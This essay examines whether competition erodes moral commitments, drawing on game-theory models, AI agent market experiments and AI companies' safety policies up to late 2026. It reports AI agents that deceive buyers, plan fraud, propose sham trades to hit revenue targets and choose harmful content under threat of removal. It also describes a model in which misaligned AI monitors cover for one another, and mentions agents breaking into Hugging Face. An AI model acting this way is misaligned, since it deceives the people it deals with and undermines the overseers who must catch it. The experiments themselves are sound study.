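A firm or state can put off pursuing an aim until it is stronger, but it can't put off following most rules without breaking them. Someone who wants to cure a disease can earn money first, but a factory owner who hires children for 50 years in order to oppose child labour afterwards has already broken the rule against it. Britain could not have kept its commitment to end the slave trade if it had gone on trading slaves until it outgrew its rivals. Most of the commitments that firms and states have struggled to keep, such as refusing to pay bribes or lay mines, are rules that forbid a way of competing.

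Waiting also works only if the actor still wants the same thing at the end. Some people give to charity while they are young because they expect to care less when they are older. Companies change hands, and a new owner has no duty to carry out the previous owner's plan to be generous later. AI may make it easier to preserve an actor's goals if they can be stored as reliably as files. But developers do not know how to ensure that a much more capable successor will keep the same goals, and a less careful rival can get ahead while they check.

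### Rivals that only want to grow

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false, and the example that worries him most is an actor with "locust-like" values, which wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would get a civilisation to the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it and a good civilisation could agree not to burn any. Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn galaxies. They are like the investor who would never accept a tax on growth.

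A 1% speed advantage matters more over longer distances. If two civilisations start ten light years apart and one is 1% faster, the slower one gets there first only within a ball about 500 light years in radius, about a hundredth as wide as the Milky Way, and the faster one takes everything else. If the speeds differ by one part in a trillion, the ball's radius is about 5 trillion light years. Because the universe is expanding, no ship could reach a galaxy anywhere near that far away, so the two would share what is reachable about equally.

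An instruction to build good lives later might slow a ship by as little as one part in a trillion. Refusing to burn galaxies would slow it far more. A good civilisation racing against locusts might therefore also have to burn most of the galaxies it reached, and could stop only when there was nowhere left to race to. It would keep its share of the territory but lose much of the territory's value.

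A reader of Carlsmith's transcript objected that locusts could not take what others already held. The reader put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons to expect defence to be easier. Distance means that an attack takes a lot of resources and brings little reward, and a cloud of dust around a star would almost certainly destroy anything that arrived at close to the speed of light.

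Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this, and nobody has evidence from actual wars in space. Strong defences would also protect only territory already settled. They would not slow locusts in a race for empty galaxies, and would let them keep whatever they reached first. The same reader noted that a race to launch could disadvantage people who want to stop and think.

Carlsmith lists several actors less extreme than locusts who cannot simply copy a ruthless rival. Some will not lie or steal. Others care about the people whom the winning strategy would hurt, so winning that way would defeat their purpose. Anyone who protects frail human beings has something to defend that a rival lacks. An actor who insists that its successors share its values has to spend time and money checking them. Less reflective actors may win by mistake, because they never ask whether they would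 approve of what they are doing.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds blackmail to the argument. A group that cares about many lives, including its own members', cannot convincingly threaten to release a deadly virus, but a reckless group can. Better technology for mass killing would therefore give the reckless group more power, even if nobody ever released a virus.

Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that a world of locusts would have value. The locusts would need high intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any mind that can think about itself may be conscious. He compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. Still, he thinks it plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad, so he favours some restraint on it, despite the dangers of the control this would require.

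### Competition that rewards cooperation

Millidge draws a more hopeful lesson from nature. In a December 2025 keynote in San Diego, he used the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. By Alexander's argument, one super-plankton should have replaced all the others long ago, yet there are many species. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares it to weak countries forming an alliance against a strong one.

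Millidge argues that competition also produced human beings and their kindness. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone, and anger at cheats keeps the group together. If AI systems compete with one another, they may develop similar habits for the same reasons.

Millidge's argument depends on competitors meeting again and remembering what happened. Suppose two traders each earn 3 when both are honest and 1 when both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the victim 0. When they meet only once, this is a Prisoners' Dilemma, and both cheat. Now suppose each deal has an even chance of leading to another, and once either trader cheats, both cheat from then on. Two honest traders can expect two deals and a total of 6 each. A trader who cheats from the start gets 5 from the first deal and can expect 1 more from later deals, also 6 in total. If the chance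 of another deal is more than even, honesty earns more.

Millidge names other conditions, such as roughly equal power and gains from working together. AI systems might meet some of them better than people do. They may remember every past deal, and they may be able to inspect one another's code, which would make lying hard. But some AI systems may become so powerful that they need nobody's cooperation, or so good at calculating that they cooperate only when cheating would not benefit them. An AI system that could send out copies of itself would avoid the disloyal generals and corrupt officials who have limited the size of human empires.

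People who commented on the talk accepted much of this but doubted that it would help anyone. One said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another argued that an AI system that cooperates only because it benefits from doing so will betray its partners as soon as the benefit ends. Humans cooperate impressively with one another, but a third commenter called our treatment of other animals "not encouraging". Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out.

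In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects the comparison between AI and animals. Animals compete for food and mates, so evolution has given them a drive to dominate. An AI system does not have to feed or defend itself, and it spreads only if people find it useful. Heylighen concludes that competition makes AI submissive rather than selfish. He sees flattery as the danger. Some people have become paranoid or suicidal after a chatbot encouraged their delusions.

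This is a good objection to the idea that AI systems must turn selfish because animals did. It is less reassuring about moral commitments, because what is useful to a customer can harm somebody else, and selection for usefulness favours lax conduct if customers want it. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught is useful to its owner. New York drivers chose garages that passed polluting cars, although the garages were not trying to dominate anybody.

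Selection for usefulness also protects people only if they can recognise a harmful system and reject it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how often they would have to succeed. In the model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants, meaning those that care about people, leave a share *x* of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread whenever

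*σ* × *q* < *x*

If aligned AI systems leave 10% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half the misaligned ones and take 30% of their resources, the misaligned systems lose 15% on average and die out. If monitors catch only one in five, the average loss is 6% and the misaligned systems take over. For aligned systems to keep up, the expected penalty for misalignment has to be at least as large as the share they leave to humans. Losing customers or being withdrawn by developers also counts as a penalty, so Heylighen may be right for as long as people can tell which systems are harmful.

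The result is more worrying if AI systems do the monitoring. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors never report misaligned systems, so every misaligned system also weakens the checks on the others. In the example with a 15% expected loss, misaligned systems die out if they start as less than a third of the population and take over if they start as more. A company could therefore see its AI systems behave well for years and still lose control if one new batch pushed the misaligned share above that threshold.

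### An AI that cannot cheat

Hendrycks's loose agent never did worse than the strict one because others treated both the same. In practice, people may prefer to deal with an agent that cannot cheat them, which could offset the strict agent's disadvantage. Ao and Wu (2026) modeled this effect in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* and found that it can eliminate itself.

Strangers meet once, and each has an AI agent that makes the deal. The payoffs are the same as for the two traders, and Ao and Wu label each payoff with a letter.

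| | The other side is honest | The other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You are honest** | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| **You cheat** | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

The order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* makes this a Prisoners' Dilemma. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always cheat. Others, whom Ao and Wu call conditional cooperators, get extra satisfaction, *b*, from a deal in which both sides are honest. If *b* is 3, such a deal is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by cheating. They would like to be honest with other honest people, but nobody can tell who is selfish.

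Without AI, a conditional cooperator will be honest only if the other side is at least 50% likely to be honest too. Honesty earns 6 if the other side is honest and 0 if it cheats, while cheating earns 5 or 1, so at even odds both average 3. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone therefore cheats and earns 1, including the people who would have preferred not to cheat.

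Now let people choose between an ordinary AI agent, which can do either, and a moral one, which can only be honest. Each side sees which agent the other has chosen before the deal. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral agent knows that it will be honest, and so is honest in return. A selfish person cheats it. For the first conditional cooperator to adopt a moral agent, meeting a fellow cooperator now brings 6 instead of 1, a gain of 5, and meeting a selfish person brings 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, the moral agent is worth having when 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means when *x* is above one-sixth. The general threshold is

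*x* > (*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *S*)

When *x* is between one-sixth and one-half, the moral agent brings about honest deals that would not have happened without it. Not all conditional cooperators use it; when *x* is 40%, 70% do. Those with ordinary agents can still be honest when they meet a moral one, and they protect themselves against everybody else.

Selfish people gain most from it, because they get 5 every time they meet a moral agent. Ao and Wu assume that types of people who earn more money become more common over time, regardless of their satisfaction. The table shows the results of their formulas at several points in this process.

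| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral agent | Their average earnings | Selfish people's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% (one-sixth) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the start, everybody earns more on average than the 1 they would get without the moral agent. But selfish people earn much more than the others, so their numbers grow, and each conditional cooperator then has less reason to use an agent that selfish people can exploit. When the share of conditional cooperators falls to one-sixth, nobody uses the agent, everybody cheats again, and the share stops falling. Without the moral agent, it would have stayed at 40%.

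Hendrycks's argument also predicts that the constrained AI will disappear, but for a different reason. His constrained agent loses because its rules cost its owner money. In Ao and Wu's model, people want the moral agent because of its rules, but it loses its market as those people become rarer. Selection acts on the customers, so this happens even though no customer abandons a principle and no AI company goes bankrupt for having one.

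Making the moral agent less reliable does not help conditional cooperators. If it can cheat on one occasion in ten, it becomes slightly more attractive because its users can sometimes defend themselves, and they keep using it until conditional cooperators fall to about 16% of the population. Making the agent harder to recognise slows the decline because it then benefits its users less. If the other side can tell which agent it is facing only 80% of the time, the decline stops at about 21%.

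The right to refuse a deal can change the result. Suppose that people who see an ordinary agent can walk away, and that walking away gives them a lower payoff than an honest deal but a higher one than being cheated. In one stable outcome, everybody, including selfish people, uses the moral agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to an ordinary agent would find nobody to cheat. Everybody gets a payoff of 3, so neither type displaces the other.

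If people don't expect others to refuse, selfish people can instead keep their advantage, and in some cases conditional cooperators decline further than before. For example, if walking away has a payoff of 0.5, selfish people can have the advantage even when only one person in twelve is a conditional cooperator. Ao and Wu's model does not determine which outcome a society would reach. Conditional cooperators do not earn more than selfish people in any of the outcomes, so refusal can stop their decline but cannot reverse it.

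How well the model applies to real AI depends mostly on how people's characters change. Ao and Wu assume that selfishness spreads because selfish people do better, but they do not say how long this takes. If it happens through upbringing over several generations, AI agents will have changed beyond recognition by then. If people simply copy successful colleagues, it could take a few years. The moral agent in the model is also unusually naive, since it is honest even with an agent that it knows can cheat. Ao and Wu mention Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single meeting by making their own honesty depend on what they read.

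An agent that is honest only with others like it works much like a right to refuse a deal. Both help only people who can do without the deal. If walking away would leave people worse off than being cheated, they won't refuse, and Ao and Wu's original result holds again. A small supplier whose one large customer uses an ordinary agent may well be in this position.

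## 2023 to 2026: AI agents and AI companies under competition

Ao and Wu's model represents agents with equations. Since 2025, several research teams have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into small simulated markets to see whether competition changes their behavior. The companies that build these models also compete, and some have weakened promises about safety or military use. Experimenters can increase the competitive pressure on an agent while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do to a company, but they also decide which conduct the simulated market rewards.

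### Training a model on what wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. In the sales version, a model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as different characters, read both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on the two pitches. The researchers repeated this with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

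Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on products, candidates and stories not used in training. With text feedback, Llama's pitches won 55.9% of the contests and its campaign statements 54.9%, where 50% would mean no gain. Qwen barely improved at selling but won 57.5% of the social media contests. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

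The models' conduct got worse in most respects after training, although they were instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o compared each message with the material it was based on. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
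| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| False claims in posts about news | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of these changes are tiny. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by a relative 14%, or about three more in every thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained Llama both scored 2.54%, so the whole increase comes from the third. Qwen's false claims about the news nearly tripled, which is a clearer change. In one story about a bombing that killed at least 78 people, a trained model wrote that 80 had died.

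Llama's false claims about the news fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou also reran all their experiments with customers described by age, income and education instead of by a short biography. Harm fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons with this audience, compared with 2 of 20 with the original one. Misleading pitches and populist rhetoric rose in every comparison, whichever audience was used. Populism is a doubtful measure of dishonesty, though, because a candidate may sincerely believe that an elite is cheating the public.

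Nobody in the experiment decided to mislead anyone. The training kept the messages that won and discarded the rest, much as, in Alchian's account, a market changes an industry without any manager intending it. If a company trained its sales model this way, the change would be adaptation, and the company could stop it by checking messages during training. Some suppliers already restrict such training. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini because the job involved elections, but they found no such block on sales or social media.

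### Bad conduct that does not pay

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few sentences about survival could change a model's behavior at once, without the thousands of examples that training uses. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as investors in memes. In each round, an agent read a news story and an online discussion about it, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. The agent earned "karma", the points a post gets from readers' votes. Some memes were harmful, containing slurs, mockery of disabled people, invented claims about public figures or calls for violence.

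In the high-pressure version, agents were told that they would be removed from the simulation if they missed a target of 50,000 karma, and that they were to blame for a run of losses. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this prompt, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The increase appeared in the first round and did not grow, so the agents were not learning from losses.

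Sakib and colleagues tested each part of the pressure separately on three of the models. Telling an agent to earn as much karma as possible did not increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. Adding a calmly worded rule that agents who missed the target would be eliminated raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true rise could be as small as one percentage point.

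The designers had set the scores so that harm was a bad investment. A harmless meme in the right community earned six times its base score. A harmful one earned the same multiple if it stayed up, but it had a 30% chance of removal, which cost four times the base score. On average it was therefore worth

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3

times its base score, half as much as a harmless one. Harmful memes had slightly higher base scores, but the best harmful option was still worth only 53% as much as the best harmless one on average, and it was worth less in all 98 events. The prompt warned agents that harmful posts might be removed, without explaining how the scores worked.

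So the agents dropped their scruples in response to a disadvantage that did not exist, and American legislatures may have made the same mistake with child labour.

In a tournament with all ten models, the three that chose harmful memes least often, 22% to 23% of the time, took the top three places, and the two that chose them most often, 88% and 92% of the time, came last. Mistral Large came fourth despite choosing harmful memes half the time, ahead of two models that chose them 29% of the time. Sakib and colleagues conclude that ethical agents win the market, but the scoring made that result likely from the start. In a typical event, choosing harmful memes would become advantageous if moderators removed fewer than about 9% of harmful posts, and many real platforms may remove that few.

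If an owner kept the agents that earned the most, selection in this tournament would have favoured the careful models, even though the threat of removal made every model less careful.

Fines did not correct the mistake. Raising the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50% did not reduce harmful choices. Agents also chose a harmful meme more often after a removal (63%) than after a round without one (35%), but this is weaker evidence, because most of the gap may arise from the agents that post the most harmful memes also having the most memes removed.

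Pressure also changed how the agents explained themselves. Models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when they judged them outside the market setting. When they had chosen the same memes under pressure, their written reasoning mentioned a harm or risk for only 49. Sakib and colleagues counted words from a fixed list, so this measures what the models wrote, not what they had worked out. The result still matters for catching misconduct by reading an agent's reasoning.

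### Bad conduct that pays

By contrast, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, made deception more profitable per sale than honesty. GPT-4o played every buyer and seller in an online shop where only the seller knew a product's quality before the sale. An honest seller made $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one. A seller who passed off a poor product as a good one made $6 and cost the buyer $4. The only penalty was a bad rating, which other buyers saw after a delay.

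Before each round, the researchers asked the sellers about their plans. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when ratings would no longer matter. About 63% planned to come back under a new name after ruining the old one's reputation, and 43% planned to cheat early, before any ratings appeared. On average, about 46 of 357 sales were fraudulent.

In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and take the deposit if it was false. A seller caught cheating lost $2. If buyers challenge a share *q* of false claims, cheating with a deposit earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *q* is above a quarter. Fraudulent sales fell to 14 of 462, and sellers' total profit rose by about a third because buyers bought more.

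The deposits worked less well when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. Fraudulent sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a gap that could easily be chance. When the messages were about debts or higher fees, deposits cut fraud to one sale or none. Lei and colleagues think a price war weakens the protection because it reduces the profit on honest sales, which is similar to Shleifer's argument about shoes. They ran each version only five times, with a model from 2024. The sellers under pressure cheated much less than those in the first comparison, but only the sellers under pressure could message one another, so the study cannot show whether pressure itself increases fraud.

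*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a simulation from the Japanese AI company Sakana AI and an arm of the accounting firm KPMG. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two shops, and trade with one another. In one experiment, both roasters were told they would lose the job if they missed a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target.

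OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed a sham trade on the first day. Each roaster would sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, tens of times its value, and both would book $30,000 of revenue. The table shows how often such a trade went through in three runs with each rival. Some runs had a profit target instead of a revenue target, and in some of those, overpriced stock was marked down to market value at the end.

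| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, stock marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Sham trades became rare once the accounting rules made them pointless, so these agents responded to financial incentives better than the meme investors did. Adding one sentence to the prompt that banned fraud or warned of an audit also eliminated the trades at inflated prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them without any such sentence, although it had the same target and threat of replacement.

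An owner who judged roasters by revenue alone would replace Sonnet, which refused, with a model that accepted, as Hendrycks expects businesses to do, but an owner who looked at real profit would see no reason to. In separate 90-day runs with no target, Sonnet earned the most of the eight models tested, $15,925 against $14,369 for GPT-6 Astra, though the gap is well within the variation between runs.

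### Google and OpenAI in 2025

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the American military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. This was competitive selection on a very small scale, and Google lost little by withdrawing.

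In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and a colleague justified this adaptation by citing competition between countries for leadership in AI, and said they wanted democracies to lead. Google also had a commercial interest in military spending on AI, which had grown a great deal since 2018.

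Two months later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. OpenAI did not lower any standard when it added the clause, but it prepared for later adaptation by telling rivals and the public that its safeguards depend partly on what other developers do.

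### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a stronger promise than either. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted safeguards into levels and tied each level to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

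The promise always had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to act. Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

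On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer carry out research on safety. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

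Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". No rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. The company made the change in response to competition it expected, as New York's legislators changed their company law partly because they feared further losses to New Jersey.

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons other than competition. It says that the danger thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it would probably take help from national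 security agencies. A company with no competitors would have had the same trouble with vague tests and standards that could not yet be met, but it could have paused for a year without losing its place.

Anthropic's argument resembles the advice to compete now and pursue good aims later. That advice suits aims better than rules, and a promise to pause is a rule. Anthropic could reply that its real aim was always to reduce the overall danger from AI, and that the pause was only a means to that aim.

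The new policy still contains promises that depend on rivals. If Anthropic has a clear lead in very capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do the same if every competitor at that level can already make such an argument. If one rival finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development.

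Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and might lower them if others did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if others do, or if it is well ahead. The starting point can decide the outcome. Two companies that each promise to match the other will both keep strong safeguards if they start with them, but will both stay weak if they start weak, even though they are just as willing to match each other. The old arrangement also had a weakness, since a single developer that never adopted safeguards could have released everyone else from their commitments.

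Their overall verdict changed as they looked more closely. At first they disliked the loss of the pause, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model and because other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In favour of the change, they point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow. They add that the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare its models dangerous, because a dangerous model triggered expensive duties.

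### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week, Anthropic kept another commitment at a high price. In July 2025 it had won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

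President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the label could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

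OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said that this agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the two companies differed less over the limits than over who would enforce them, which weakens the case that this was another instance of selection on one contract. The penalty also differed from the kind a market imposes, because the department could tell others to stop buying as well as withdraw its own business.

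Anthropic also gained from its refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see Anthropic's limits on military use as part of a long effort to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. Even if they are right about the motive, few companies would choose a fight on this scale with the American government as marketing. Nobody has published a figure for the gains to compare with the losses. The company survived comfortably, and its share sale in November 2026, the largest on record, raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

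### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. The delay may grow if the work is unfinished in January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

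The November delay followed earlier pauses that year. By the end of July OpenAI had stopped training for a time after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By early September Anthropic had paused training too, Fortune (2026) reported. Those pauses came amid a run of incidents with runaway agents. Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay, which makes it a better example of a company giving something up for a moral aim.

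Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to bring in customers or prevent accidents, which would have been a large offset to its cost. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, so nobody knew how much they normally moved in a day. Nolan reports rumours that same weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and which could also have raised the price. Investors may also have feared a longer delay and been relieved. The opening price also doesn't show whether customers will wait for the new model or switch to a competitor's.

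A better measure of how much Anthropic thinks competition constrains it is the gap between what it does alone and what it would accept if everyone had to do it. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait alone, about a sixth to a quarter as long. In June it had argued that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). Six weeks may be short enough to avoid that. Amodei nevertheless calls the delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

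### Is there a race to the top?

None of these companies has failed or changed hands over a principle, so the record contains plenty of adaptation and hardly any selection.

| Event | What happened to the commitment | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Kept, and other firms took the work | Selection, on one contract |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Dropped | Adaptation |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Made conditional | Preparation for adaptation |
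| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Dropped before a rival forced the choice | Adaptation |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, February 2026 | Kept, with heavy losses | Partial offset, and perhaps selection on one contract |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | A new cost, freely accepted | Possible offset |

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve conduct. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, in order to start a race to the top. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also causes a race to the bottom and claims only that the race to the top is a powerful counterweight.

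The mechanism can work even though it eliminates the recruiting advantage that drives it. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on the dangers of its models, and a few good engineers a year join because of it. A rival that loses those engineers starts publishing one too. The reports then give engineers no reason to prefer Anthropic, but Anthropic no longer bears a cost that its rival avoids. The rival will copy a practice only if it costs less than the engineers are worth. A report costs little, but a long pause costs so much that a rival would match it only if the recruits were extraordinarily valuable.

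The practices that have spread so far fit that limit. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have them. Some also copied the filters that block questions about biological weapons, which Anthropic had found affordable. Governments deserve part of the credit, because 16 companies promised them at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Laxer terms may have spread as well. OpenAI added its clause about rivals six months after Anthropic widened its own escape clause, though nothing proves that one led to the other.

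Critics of the strategy focus on a tension that Amodei admits. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Shortly before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day trading began. Other critics doubt the company's sincerity. After Anthropic suggested a global slowdown earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

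Amodei claims that the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, but nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check. Anthropic's delay of its next Claude model allows a narrower test. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to follow it. If the race to the top extends to expensive measures, some of those companies should begin delaying their own models before an accident forces them to.

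## 2015 to 2026: whether coordination could protect moral commitments

Anthropic's six-week delay gives any rival that keeps training a chance to catch up. If every developer had to wait six weeks, none would lose its place. A private agreement, a law or a treaty can impose a common rule like that, and in the past decade people have proposed all three, for chicken farming as well as for AI.

### What a common rule needs

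A common rule works if someone can detect breaches, if the penalty for a breach exceeds the gain, and if outsiders who never accepted the rule can't take the business. Britain's treaties against the slave trade long failed to meet the last condition, because slavers could sail under the flag of a country that had not signed. Penalties under the OECD bribery convention have been weak, since most members had never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery when Brewster reported on them in 2014.

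Where a government enforces the rule, the fine needed to deter violations depends on how often inspectors catch them. If a mill earns an extra £100 a year by overworking children, and an inspector catches it one year in five, the fine must be more than £500.

Competitors with no government above them can punish a breach only by breaking the rule too. In the first child labour table, each owner gets 2 when both refuse to hire children, 3 for hiring alone and 1 when both hire. Suppose the two meet in round after round, with a chance *δ* of another round each time. One owner starts hiring in secret, the other notices after *k* rounds, and from then on both hire. Keeping the rule is worth 2/(1 − *δ*) in total, and breaking it is worth (3 − 2*δ*^*k*)/(1 − *δ*), so keeping it pays when

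*δ*^*k* ≥ ½

| Rounds before the rival notices | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 12 | 94% |

An agreement that relies on the threat of retaliation is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect, because both sides must be more confident that the contest will continue. Such an agreement fails completely if a short period of cheating could decide the contest, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate. Some people fear that AI development could be a contest of this kind, since a company whose models build better models might gain a permanent lead.

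### Chickens and competition law

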